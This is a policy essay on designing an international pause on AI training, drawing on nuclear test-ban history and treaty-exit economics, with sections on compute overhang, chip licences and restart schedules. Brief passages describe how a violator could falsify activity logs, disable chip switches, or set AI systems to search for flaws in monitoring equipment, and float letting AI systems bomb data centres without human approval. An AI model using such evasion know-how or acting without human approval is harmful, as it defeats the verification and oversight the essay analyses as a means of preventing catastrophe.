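France had made no promise to stop testing. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. Soviet officials complained that a NATO member was testing while its allies held back, and warned that further French tests might force the Soviet Union to resume testing. The French tests were probably more an excuse than a cause. Khrushchev was confronting the West over Berlin, and his weapons designers had new warheads to try.

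In July 1961 Khrushchev told the Soviet weapons designers that tests would resume in the autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev overruled him. The Geneva test-ban talks continued. Moscow announced its decision on 30 August and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. It carried out 59 tests before the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, of about 50 megatons, on 30 October.

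The United States was much less ready. It carried out a small underground test on 15 September, but its atmospheric tests began only on 25 April 1962, 236 days after the Soviet series began. Part of the delay came from President John F. Kennedy's reluctance to test at all. But he also said in a broadcast in March 1962 that keeping laboratories on standby had proved impossible, because the best scientists will not keep preparing an experiment that may never happen. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

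In 1962 the United States carried out 96 tests and the Soviet Union 79, making it the busiest year of testing ever. From 1959 to 1962 the two countries averaged 61 tests a year, compared with 111 in 1958 and 48 in 1957. The moratorium therefore seems to have moved many tests to other years rather than prevented them, though nobody can know how many there would have been without it.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both leaders, but they still disagreed about inspections. Moscow offered two or three a year, and Washington asked for seven. In July 1963 the negotiators left out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors, and finished the treaty in about ten days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which France never signed, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and took effect on 10 October 1963.

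The United States planned for the collapse of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty before it took effect. The American military chiefs made their support conditional on four safeguards: an active programme of underground tests, well-staffed laboratories, better detection of foreign tests, and a standing ability to resume testing in the atmosphere promptly. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

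Parties to an AI pause could copy some of this. Their chips would stay switched on, so the head-start example assumed a restart of only ten days. But Kennedy's remark about scientists applies to AI researchers too, and a laboratory whose best people had left would need much longer. A government that can assign researchers to a project would have an advantage over one that relies on private companies. A cap that still allows small training runs would help keep teams together, as underground testing did for the weapons laboratories.

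### How idle chips speed up a restart

Stockpiled chips would speed up AI development after a pause, and so would methods that researchers had discovered but not been allowed to use. Together, the chips and methods form the compute overhang. Nuclear testing is different, because leaving a test site idle does not make the next bomb any larger.

The most detailed estimate of its size is for the slowdown in Plan A. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends this plan through a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They hold back new algorithms but let computing power grow. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who led the work, described spreading over perhaps a decade what might otherwise take a single year.

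The plan is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and each better version speeds up the next. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that an explosion would be far faster if the deal broke down later. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about fivefold a year for three years from 2030, making it roughly 100 times larger by the start of 2033. It grows fivefold again over the next year and about 1.6-fold a year after that, which multiplies it by nearly another 100 by 2040.

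The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in computing power would make the explosion about five times faster. If computing power grows by a factor of C, the speed therefore rises by a factor of

5^(log₁₀ C), or about C^0.7.

A hundredfold rise gives a factor of 25, and a ten-thousandfold rise gives 625. If the explosion would have taken a year with the chips of 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

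These figures assume that AI systems could already do nearly all AI research when the deal broke down, and that a violator could use most of the world's chips, or a similar number of its own, for the task. They also assume that the fivefold rule holds across a ten-thousandfold increase, which is the least certain assumption. Some experiments take a fixed time no matter how many chips are available, so the benefit of extra chips might shrink. The table shows how much the results depend on the rule. The first row applies the rule to the example pause, with a chip stock that doubles every year for five years.

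| Growth in computing power | Time for a year's progress, if each tenfold rise speeds it up 5 times | If 3 times | If 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times (example pause, 2027 to 2032) | 32 days | 70 days | 129 days |
| 100 times (Plan A by 2033) | 15 days | 41 days | 91 days |
| 10,000 times (Plan A by 2040) | 14 hours | 4.5 days | 23 days |

Even under the most cautious rule, an intelligence explosion in 2040 would be over in 23 days, less than the 30 days allowed for a panel to decide on a breach.

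Plan A would also add to the stock of unused methods. Companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and the governments would then ban those they judged too dangerous. A violator could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. Through the 2030s, more companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, so each government would have more rivals to watch.

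This matters a great deal to somebody who thinks the present race is 10% likely to kill everyone and expects a chip shortage to prevent an intelligence explosion, because the pause would have removed that shortage. Forethought grants that it matters little to somebody who thinks the risk is already 99%.

### What Plan A would do after a breakdown

Plan A proposes destroying most of the computing power built since the agreement, an approach it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, explained the idea in a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Every new American chip would need a regular coded message from China to keep working, and every new Chinese chip would need one from the United States.

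The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, in case somebody found a way round the codes. If the deal broke down, China could seize the American sites, though the staff would presumably wreck the chips before they left. Kokotajlo thinks such a seizure is much less likely to start a world war than a Chinese missile strike on data centres in northern Virginia. The sites have to be close to the rival because, if they were further away, the owner might defend them successfully or the rival might decide that seizing them was not worth the trouble.

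Each country would keep a protected reserve of chips that the other could not reach. The reserves would match the shares of chips that countries held before the deal, which Forethought gives as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. By 2040 in the scenario, the shares of working chips have shifted to 35%, 20% and 45%. Destroying the new data centres would roughly restore the old balance of chips, but it would not erase what countries had learned since the deal.

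Canadians might not welcome an enormous Chinese installation placed there so that it could be destroyed. Kokotajlo replies that another country could take it, and that many would want to, because a host could ask for a share of the computing power and would itself be able to destroy the site. He expects difficult bargaining over who gets that ability. He has also met people who would never put American data centres in Mongolia and others who would never trust a switch inside a chip, which is one reason the plan includes both measures.

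### How likely a breakdown is

A Plan A supplement on the decline of the deal estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or deteriorate significantly within ten years, so there is a good chance that these measures would be needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, bases its expectation of trouble on the arms control record, citing the collapse of the Iran deal and the end of New START. A few treaties cannot support a precise figure, and the 50% includes deterioration short of collapse. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6.7% a year. The deal would then have a 19% chance of failing in its first three years and a 31% chance of failing in the next seven, when the overhang would be larger.

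The other main danger is a covert project. One of the plan's writers puts the chance at about 20% that a hidden project would overtake the open ones, or come close enough to force the parties to act. The supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. In one branch of the scenario, such a project has the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with some 100 million doing AI research in the open.

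Astral Codex Ten uses a less favourable figure, with inspectors tracing 98.5% of existing chips. It estimates that a project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The fivefold rule gives a similar answer, since a project with a 67th of the chips would take about 19 years to make a year's progress. But a hidden project could copy whatever the open ones published, which is why, under Plan A, progress would preferably come from adding chips, which inspectors can count.

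Kokotajlo has a good reply to people who think a small hidden project would be much faster than this. If such a project could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, the large companies could do it in a few months today, and the case for an agreement would be stronger.

The writer who gave the 20% estimate thinks breakdown is the bigger danger of the two, because it is more likely and its results would be only slightly less bad. Whether a pause is worth that danger depends on four numbers. Let r be the risk of catastrophe without a pause, s the risk if the pause holds, k the risk if it collapses, and b the chance that it collapses. The pause reduces the overall risk if

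(1 − b)s + bk < r.

Suppose b is 50%. Someone who thinks a pause that holds would cut the risk from 10% to 2% should support it only if a collapse would leave the risk below 18%. Someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 80% to 20% should support it in any case, because no collapse could raise the risk enough to outweigh the benefit.

The same writer concedes that a poorly run slowdown could do harm by using up political support and leaving more chips in the world. The writer still gives a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps a 50% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 20% for no slowdown and 95% for Plan A done well. Kokotajlo is less confident about Plan A and sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it.

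### Whether the threat would work

Forethought doubts that mutual destruction would prevent a fast intelligence explosion. Detection might be delayed, and if a year's progress takes two weeks, a violator that stays hidden for four days gains more than three months. It could use those days to copy its new models and methods to a safe place, and so keep its lead even if it lost its data centres. It could also set millions of expert-level AI systems to search for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Forethought suggests that all AI systems should have safeguards against such work, but admits that people strengthening the equipment also need to study its flaws.

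Under Kokotajlo's Plan A, research data centres would publish logs of their activity as it happened, so rival companies, foreign governments and academics could all notice a dangerous experiment at once. Monthly inspections would leave a company weeks to cheat between visits. Live logs seem to work well against a company that breaks the rules openly, but they work less well against a government that has learned to falsify them, which is the case Forethought has in mind. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes permanent inspectors inside the companies, who would use the companies' own monitoring systems and watch employees at work. These inspectors would at least give the other side a source of information besides the logs.

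Destruction might also take too long. A violator could disable the switches in its chips beforehand, disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to hold its own data centres for a few days. Keeping each country's military out of the region where its data centres stand would be one precaution. If a third power such as Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe might cheat together.

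Forethought worries most that a government able to destroy its rival's chips might decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it strikes first. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage the side that is supposed to punish a violation. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's. China would suffer a certain and immediate loss, and the United States might keep the lead it gained by cheating.

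China would have a further reason to hesitate, because by Forethought's figures it would go from having about half as many chips as the United States to having a tenth as many. The reserves that might persuade the United States to sign would therefore make China's threat hard to believe. Plan A would also expose chip factories and robots to destruction, not just data centres, because a country that kept them could rebuild quickly. By the late 2030s, these might make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia persuaded the American government to relax export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger lobbying against a decision of this size.

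Kokotajlo accepts that destroying the chips would have an enormous cost. He regards that cost as useful because it would stop governments from using the threat in a quarrel over tariffs. They would destroy the chips only to prevent something worse. The other governments would let an American company go ahead only if they thought the danger fairly small, and they would have had years of slower progress to study it. He grants that they might be wrong, and calls bad decisions by regulators his greatest concern.

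His reply would be stronger if the harm from destroying the chips stayed the same over time. Suppose a government counts the loss of its independence, or of everyone's lives, as 100 units of harm. If destroying the chips does 5 units, the government should act to remove a risk of at least 5%. Once AI runs much of the economy and the harm has risen to 40, it should act only to remove a risk of at least 40%. The threat to destroy the chips would therefore become less believable. Over the same years, the overhang would make an intelligence explosion more dangerous by leaving less time to decide.

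As a fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but it would also make any error catastrophic. With the 2% chance of a false finding per quarter assumed earlier, such a system would more likely than not destroy the data centres by mistake within ten years. No government could responsibly switch it on unless it were far more accurate than that.

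### Building fewer chips

The parties could avoid much of the problem by limiting chip production. Forethought leans towards this for Plan A, with a ban on new data centres and chip factories while developers slowly improve the software. If the agreement broke down, everyone would have to build the missing chips before they could move at full speed. The parties could also reverse this decision later, since adding chips is much easier than persuading governments to scrap valuable data centres.

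*AI 2040* takes the other course mainly for safety. With plenty of chips, developers can use methods that are ten times less efficient but easier to supervise, such as models that reason in readable text instead of strings of numbers nobody can follow. Better algorithms also leak to hidden projects, and nobody can uninvent them. Kokotajlo still calls Forethought's version a "very reasonable alternative plan" and says he would be happy with it.

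These reasons for building more chips apply less to a true pause. Under a cap of 10^24 operations, new chips would mostly run old models for more customers, and developers would have little use for a method that needed ten times more training. A production limit would therefore reduce economic growth somewhat, with little loss of safety. If the chip stock in the example grew by 20% a year instead of doubling, it would be 2.5 times as large after five years. By the fivefold rule, a year's progress would then take about six months after a collapse, compared with 32 days if the stock had kept doubling.

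Inspectors could probably enforce such a limit. *AI breakout time* compares AI chips with the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because both depend on advanced technology from suppliers that governments can monitor and restrict. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. Some people would go further and dismantle those factories and their machines, expecting the industry to need 10 to 20 years to recover. But hidden chips matter more when there are fewer legal ones. A secret project with 100,000 chips would pose little threat to Plan A's data centres but might lead the world if everyone else had given up their chips. Chips wear out, though, and a project that could not replace them might not last long enough to benefit.

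### Chips that need a licence

Shutdown devices, which Scher and colleagues mention in connection with the MIRI draft, would let one party stop another's chips without force. One form is a licence that expires:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secure component that can recognise the rival government's digital signature.
2. The rival sends a signed licence that names the chip and an expiry date.
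3. The chip works until that date and then stops unless it has received a new licence.
4. If the agreement collapses, the rival sends no more licences.

The rival would not need to see what the chip was doing, and it could reverse a mistake by sending a new licence. A government might hesitate for days before bombing a data centre, but it could withhold a week's licences on moderate evidence. The other side would probably do the same, and both economies would suffer until they settled the dispute. Because this would do much less damage than destroying every new chip, the threat is easier to believe.

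The length of each licence is a difficult choice. A weekly licence could leave a violator with seven more days of work. With Plan A's 2033 chip stock, that would equal almost six months of progress at the earlier speed. A daily licence would cut this to 25 days of progress, but a failed network connection could then stop an entire country's chips. The parties could use daily licences for the largest research clusters and monthly ones for hospitals, banks and other customers, if inspectors could keep the two groups of chips apart.

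Licences also have a weakness that foreign data centres do not, because the owner holds the chips and can spend years looking for a way to bypass the secure component. It would help if inspectors took away random chips and checked whether they stopped when their licences ran out. Most existing chips have no secure component, so the scheme would at first cover only new chips, which make up the overhang.

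### Restarting in steps

The parties could also agree in advance on how fast to restart. In the example, they might agree that if the pause ended for any reason except a proven breach, the cap would rise to 10^25 operations on the first day and tenfold every 90 days after that. Both governments and all their companies would know the schedule from the beginning.

The cap alone would not slow them much. With 32 million chips running at the speed assumed earlier, a country could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about 22 hours, and smaller runs in minutes. Chips not used for training could run AI systems that do research, which would not require a large training run. The schedule should therefore also limit how many chips each side may use for AI development. If each side began with 4 million chips and doubled the number every 90 days, it would reach 32 million after 270 days. By the fivefold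 rule, a year's progress would take about four and a half months at first, which would give both sides some time to test new models and to stop if they found a danger.

A government that left the pause in order to race would have little reason to follow the schedule. Two governments that each mainly feared a sudden burst from the other might well follow it, as long as inspectors stayed to confirm that both were complying. Eisenhower's promise to announce any new tests in advance, by contrast, bound only his own country, and nobody could inspect Soviet preparations. The agreement would also need an explicit provision keeping the schedule and the inspections in force after the pause ends.

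Licences could help to enforce the schedule. Each government would license the other's chips in the agreed instalments and withhold the next instalment if the other side had gone too fast. The chips would need the secure component before the pause ended, and preferably before it began. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one or two years to prepare, and 80,000 Hours reports an initial cost of less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. If the example agreement began on 1 January 2027, it would have to rely on human inspectors until 2028 or 2029. Every chip made without the component before then would add to the stock that no licence could stop.

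## Deciding how easy exit should be

A restart schedule limits the damage when a pause ends, but drafters can also influence how often a government wants to end it. Notice periods, the return of chips and the loss of trade all discourage leaving. If these deterrents are too weak, a government can leave whenever it sees an advantage, but if they are too strong, a cautious government will not sign, and one that has signed may cheat instead of giving notice.

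### How often states leave treaties

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left such a treaty about once every ten days. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 (3.5%) had lost any member, so the exits were concentrated. Older treaties had lost members more often, perhaps because they had gone out of date.

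In many of these exits, a ministry was only dropping an obsolete treaty or moving to a revised version. Helfer's count also leaves out threats to leave, notices that a government revoked in time, and all treaties between two states. It is therefore a poor guide to the prospects of a US-China pause. Arms control treaties are more like a pause, and their record looks worse. Since 2002 the United States has left the ABM and INF treaties, Russia has suspended New START, and five European states have given notice under the landmine convention. These cases are too few to give a rate of exit.

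### Why easy exit might help

Negotiators rarely know how a treaty will affect their country in five years. A right to leave protects them from a bad outcome, so Helfer expects it to lead more states to join and to accept stricter limits. A president might agree to a cap of 10^24 operations if the country could leave on three months' notice, but insist on 10^26 if it had no lawful way out.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that a long notice period should encourage states to join, because it protects them from partners who might leave overnight. The paper draws on *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), which covers notice periods in 86 agreements. The four months that Finke recommends for an AI pause would be at the 28th percentile of those, so most of them give members longer warning. Most treaties can allow more time because they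 do not govern a technology in which the leader is only seven months ahead.

The claim about stricter limits is disputed. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) presents a model in which a country's chance of leaving depends on how deeply it has committed itself, so the possibility of exit makes it best to start with a shallower agreement. This result is not directly comparable with Helfer's, because he compares treaties that allow lawful exit with treaties that do not, while the model compares a world in which countries can renege with one in which they cannot. Nobody can force the United States or China to stay in a pause, so its drafters can choose only whether leaving is lawful. The model still gives them a reason to avoid a cap so strict that a party soon wants to escape it.

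Easy exit also gives governments an alternative to secret cheating. A state that withdraws must tell the others, gives up its vote and remains responsible for past violations, but the treaty's penalties no longer apply to it. Helfer describes an experiment with a prisoner's dilemma in which players could leave for a fixed payment. Defectors left more often than cooperators, although the researchers had expected the opposite because cooperators earned less by staying. The researchers thought that loyalty to the group had kept the cooperators in. An exit on good terms might similarly attract the members most likely to cheat, though people playing for money are weak evidence about governments.

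Forbidding exit has not kept determined states in. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and in the 1950s the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization, although neither body's rules provided for withdrawal. All came back within a few years. The organisations agreed to treat the absence as a break in participation, and returning states often paid part of their missed dues. An AI pause, unlike a health organisation, could not withstand an absence of that length.

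### Why easy exit might do harm

A government that may leave next quarter is a less reliable partner. Helfer notes that when partners can leave easily, states put less into complying because they cannot count on the agreement lasting. In an AI pause, they would keep their model-training teams on standby and buy chips for the restart, adding to the compute overhang.

States also threaten to leave as a way to bargain. The United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, won the change in airline liability it wanted, and revoked the notice before it took effect. It also left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and returned after they changed course. The economist Scott Barrett, whom Helfer quotes, calls a credible threat of withdrawal a powerful way to influence other countries.

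In a pause between two powers, either one can threaten to end the whole agreement by withdrawing. Washington could give notice of withdrawal whenever it wanted a trade concession, then revoke the notice three months later. To limit this, the agreement could bar a government that has revoked a notice from giving another for a year, unless the technical panel confirms a specific danger, such as a holdout's progress in AI.

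One departure can also lead to others. Germany, Italy and Japan were among several states that left the League of Nations in the decade before the Second World War, which is partly why the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause. By contrast, the United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020, rejoined 107 days later and has since withdrawn again. Finke reports that no other country has followed. The difference may be that American emissions do not threaten other countries' security in the short term. A large American training run might, so an AI pause seems closer to the League in this respect.

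Barrett's work on environmental treaties examines when an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Suppose twenty states could join a pause. Each state that keeps to the cap provides a safety benefit worth 1 to each of the twenty, including itself, but loses 3.5 by complying. If all twenty comply, each gets 20 − 3.5 = 16.5. A state that leaves gets 19, because it still benefits from the other 19 states' compliance and gives up nothing. The remaining states have the same incentive to leave until only four are left, with 0.5 each. If one of those four left, the other three would lose by continuing and would stop, so all four stay. The self-enforcing pause therefore has four of the twenty possible members.

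Drafters can change this by reserving a benefit for members, such as access to chips. In the example, a state that leaves avoids a burden of 3.5 but loses 1 in safety, so any benefit worth more than 2.5 would keep all twenty in. Helfer makes a similar point about trade agreements, which can allow easy withdrawal because a country that leaves also loses the lower tariffs. Drafters can instead release every party as soon as one leaves. A departing state would then get nothing if the others resumed training, but a single government in difficulty could end the pause for the other nineteen.

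For a small group of states, Helfer suggests requiring all of them to ratify and then barring withdrawal. The five countries around the Caspian Sea took this approach when they removed the withdrawal clause from their draft treaty on pollution. The method suits pollution better than AI, because a country that pollutes the Caspian for three months gains no decisive advantage over its neighbours.

### A price that deters without excluding

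Treaties can also allow an exit but make it costly. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) study escape clauses, which let a country break a trade commitment temporarily. For example, when cheap imports threaten a politically important industry, the government may raise tariffs for a while if it compensates its trading partners, and then it returns to the agreement.

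In their model, a government keeps its promise when the gain from breaking it is smaller than the payment required to escape. When the gain is larger, the government pays, breaks the promise, and later returns to compliance. If the required payment is so high that the government would rather lose the whole agreement, it leaves. Nobody has to force it to pay, because paying preserves cooperation that it still wants. An international body only has to confirm that it paid.

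The model predicts that governments will use less burdensome escapes more often. Complaints about unfairly priced imports require no compensation to the exporting country, and American petitioners filed 77 of them between 1994 and 1999, about 13 a year. The more burdensome safeguard procedure had 92 cases between 1975 and 1990, about six a year, and only 13 industries won protection. The periods differ, so these figures support the prediction only roughly.

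The same reasoning applies to permanent exit. Suppose staying in a pause is worth 10 to a government in a normal year. Each year there is a 10% chance of a crisis that makes staying ruinous, in which case the government leaves and pays an exit price c. On average, a year of membership is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1c = 9 − 0.1c.

The government joins only if this is above zero, so c must be below 90. If leaving in a normal year just to get ahead would gain it 30, c must also be above 30 to prevent that. Any value between 30 and 90 therefore works.

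If the chance of a crisis rises to 25%, a year of membership is worth 7.5 − 0.25c, and the upper limit on the exit penalty falls to 30. A penalty low enough for the government to join is then too low to stop it leaving for advantage. In general, if the chance of a crisis is p, the upper limit is 10(1 − p)/p. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the pause. At 10%, a government can expect nine good years before the crisis, worth 90 in total, so it will accept a penalty of up to 90 when the crisis comes.

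| Chance of crisis each year | Highest price the government accepts | Prices that work if leaving for advantage gains 30 | Prices that work if it gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 30 to 190 | 10 to 190 |
| 10% | 90 | 30 to 90 | 10 to 90 |
| 25% | 30 | None | 10 to 30 |
| 40% | 15 | None | 10 to 15 |

Reducing the gain from opportunistic withdrawal is therefore better than raising the penalty for leaving, because a government in real trouble has to face the penalty too. The simplest way is to let the other parties resume training on the day a withdrawal takes effect. If that reduced the gain from 30 to 10, some penalty would work even with a 25% chance of crisis.

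### What could set the price in practice

The agreement can itself impose part of the penalty for leaving, for instance by requiring a departing government to forfeit a deposit or return chips. Many investment treaties bar withdrawal for the first ten years and continue to protect existing investments after a party withdraws, so that a government cannot attract a foreign factory, leave the treaty and then seize the factory. Ten years would be far too long for an AI pause, but a party that receives chips at the start could accept a bar on withdrawal of perhaps six months.

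The other consequences of leaving would depend on how other governments react, which drafters cannot control. Helfer thinks that a state which rarely leaves treaties and explains itself suffers little damage to its reputation, while one that leaves repeatedly suffers much more. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, argues that leaving mainly damages relations with the treaty's other members, who then ratify fewer agreements with the state that left. If so, leaving a two-party pause would do a government little harm, because the only other member is a rival that already distrusts it. The government would suffer more if it left a pause among fifty states that included most of its allies.

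Sanctions from outside the treaty may not deter a country from leaving, especially a large one. American law allows trade sanctions against countries that defy the international whaling rules, even if they have left the whaling convention or never joined it. Whaling countries have left the convention or threatened to leave it more than a dozen times. According to studies Helfer cites, the United States had never imposed the sanctions, because its relations with countries such as Japan and Russia mattered more. A government considering leaving an AI pause would probably expect similar restraint from its main trading partners.

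### What the price cannot do

An exit price can discourage a government from leaving, but it cannot repair the harm if the government leaves anyway. Suppose each departure carries a 2% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and the rest of the world values the harm from that catastrophe at 100,000. The expected harm is 2,000, far more than the 90 the government would agree to pay. No government would join a pause with an exit price high enough to cover the harm, and nobody could collect that price after a catastrophe.

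Making exit harder also doesn't prevent departures in a real crisis, when we assume staying would be ruinous. If two parties each face an independent 10% risk of such a crisis every year, the pause has only about a 12% chance of lasting ten years, however hard it is to leave. People who think a collapse could be fatal should therefore care more about reducing the number of crises that force a party out.

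The example also leaves out cheating. Suppose a party that trains in secret faces a 40% chance of detection and a penalty of 100. Its expected penalty for cheating is then 40, so if the penalty for leaving is higher than that, it will cheat instead. This shrinks the workable range of exit penalties from 30–90 to 30–40. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty for cheating is only 20, and no exit penalty prevents opportunism. Drafters can therefore raise the exit penalty only if inspectors are good at finding hidden training.

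### Charging less for a good reason

Most treaties let a state leave without giving reasons, and arms control treaties usually let it judge its own reasons. In the example, an exit price that depended on the reason would help a great deal. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 25%, a level at which no single price worked. A government could leave free if a technical panel confirmed the crisis, and would otherwise pay 60. If the panel is right 80% of the time, a government in a real crisis pays 12 on average (20% of 60), well below its limit of 30. One that invents a crisis pays 48 on average (80% of 60), more than the 30 it would gain.

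This depends on a panel being able to check a government's reasons for leaving, so the free exit should apply only to grounds that the agreement names, such as an AI advance by a holdout. A government that cited only its supreme interests could still leave, but it would have to give full notice and forfeit its deposit.

The panel should rule before the withdrawal takes effect but have no power to prevent it. If the panel could block an exit, a government that expected to lose would have a reason to skip the procedure and start training secretly.

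### Suspension for a limited time

Suppose half the crises in the example are short enough for a party to suspend an obligation and then return. Each party's annual chance of leaving for good falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance that the pause lasts ten years rises from 12% to about 36%. Joining also becomes more attractive. If a party loses 60 by leaving and 15 by suspending, a year of membership is worth 5.25 on average, compared with 3 if the only choice is to leave.

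Rosendorff and Milner's argument for temporary escape works well in trade, because a government can remove a tariff when the emergency is over. But models trained while the cap is suspended still exist after it is restored. If suspending the cap had much milder consequences than leaving the agreement, a party could suspend it several times and get most of the benefit of leaving without facing the harsher consequences.

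The penalty for suspending an obligation should therefore depend on which obligation it is. During a military alert, China might want to keep foreign inspectors out of one data centre for 14 days. If the chips there were off, and inspectors could check sealed power meters afterwards, the suspension would do little harm and could carry almost no penalty. Suspending the cap should carry almost as heavy a penalty as leaving the agreement.

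Even then, the other party would need compensation. Under international trade rules, a country that raises one barrier should lower another or accept equivalent barriers from its partners. If the United States had to train a model with 10^25 operations to defend against a cyberattack, it could give up its next ten runs at the cap, which together would use the same amount of computation. But it would still have the advantage of the larger model. China should therefore be able to choose an equal training allowance for itself instead, and both models should stay in inspected data centres. Every suspension also needs a final date, after which the party either complies again or gives notice of withdrawal. North Korea's open-ended suspension of its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty caused confusion for a decade.

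### Three AI proposals compared

The MIRI draft sets by far the heaviest exit penalty, since a departing state must wait a year and give up nearly all its AI chips. This makes sense if staying is worth much more than 10 a year. A government that thinks a race would probably kill everyone might put the value at 1,000, and with a 10% chance of crisis it would accept an exit penalty of up to 9,000. Helfer notes that strict exit terms also make states that are not serious about complying less likely to join. That might be useful with smaller states, but a pause without the United States or China would achieve little, so drafters can't use the clause to screen out either of those two.

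Scher and colleagues also describe how countries could build up to their full agreement in stages. Leaving could become harder in stages too. In the first year, when the inspections are untested, a party could leave easily. Stricter exit terms would apply only after the parties confirmed them in a later vote, when each would know more about the other's conduct.

Finke would include a right to withdraw only because a holdout state might be able to develop frontier AI. Without such a state, Finke would omit the clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM and non-proliferation treaties. The naval treaty is odd support for omitting the clause, because Japan ended that treaty for everyone by giving notice. A holdout is also only one possible source of crisis. A new training method could make the cap useless, or a new government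 could conclude that the danger was exaggerated. Without holdouts, the chance of a crisis might be 5% instead of 25%, which would justify making exit harder, but an exit would still be needed.

Under Plan A, a breakdown would destroy most of the computing power built since the deal, so a country that left would forfeit much of what it had gained. A government that can lose only what it gained by joining has little to fear from joining, however likely a crisis is. The worked example does not capture this advantage. The loss from leaving also grows with time. If the gains accumulate at 10 a year, the loss exceeds the opportunist's 30 after three years.

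Before then, a party could still profit by leaving, so Plan A would need another deterrent for the early years. The forfeit is also incomplete, since nobody can take back income already spent or knowledge researchers have acquired. More seriously, either country's departure would destroy both countries' gains. The country with less to lose could win concessions by threatening to leave, and the threat would grow more powerful every year. A deposit would avoid this, because only the departing country would lose it.

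### Two superpowers with good verification

If the United States and China can detect each other's hidden training, each has less to gain from leaving, because the other would see it resume and could resume at the same time. In the example, with a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of crisis, any exit penalty from 10 to 90 would work. The parties should choose one near the bottom of that range, such as three months' notice and the return of any chips they received. A larger penalty would deter little more and would make both less willing to sign.

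The MIRI terms would be excessive here unless both governments already saw the danger as their drafters do. Following Finke's advice to leave out the withdrawal clause would also be a mistake, because a government in a crisis would have no clear lawful way to withdraw. Forfeiting gains could work if each country lost only its own gains.

### The same superpowers with a holdout catching up

A capable holdout makes a crisis more likely. If the annual chance of a crisis rises from 10% to 25%, and a power gains 30 by leaving for advantage, no single exit penalty works for the two powers. Finke's short notice period suits this case best, but it helps only after the pause has failed.

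An escalator clause could prevent much of the problem by raising the cap without anyone leaving. If it resolved three-fifths of the crises, the chance of a crisis that forced a party out would fall back to 10%, and prices between 30 and 90 would work again. For the remaining cases, a party could leave free of charge once the panel had confirmed that the holdout was ahead. Under the MIRI draft, the parties would instead try to stop the holdout, and success would also reduce the risk of a crisis. If they failed, the two governments would be bound by a restriction that no longer protected them and would have to give up most of their chips to leave.

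### Companies under one government

A voluntary pause among companies is the easiest kind to leave. If five companies each had a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one left would be 41%. If the first departure freed the others, the pause would last about two and a half years on average. The companies could post large deposits, but they would need an outside body to hold the money and decide whether a company had left.

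A government can prevent companies from withdrawing by making the pause a legal requirement. The usual arguments for easy exit are weaker for companies. A law binds a company without its consent, and the government can search its offices, fine it and prosecute its managers. A crisis for one company usually means lost revenue or bankruptcy, which the government can address with a loan or let happen without endangering the country. A regulator could grant exemptions for particular experiments, but if one company breaks the rules, the regulator should stop it rather than let its rivals exempt themselves.

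The companies could still face foreign competition, and some might try to move abroad. The law would need export controls on their chips and models, and a procedure for relaxing the limits if foreign laboratories caught up. The government should make that decision and apply it to every company on the same day, so that none gains a head start by lobbying to be released early.
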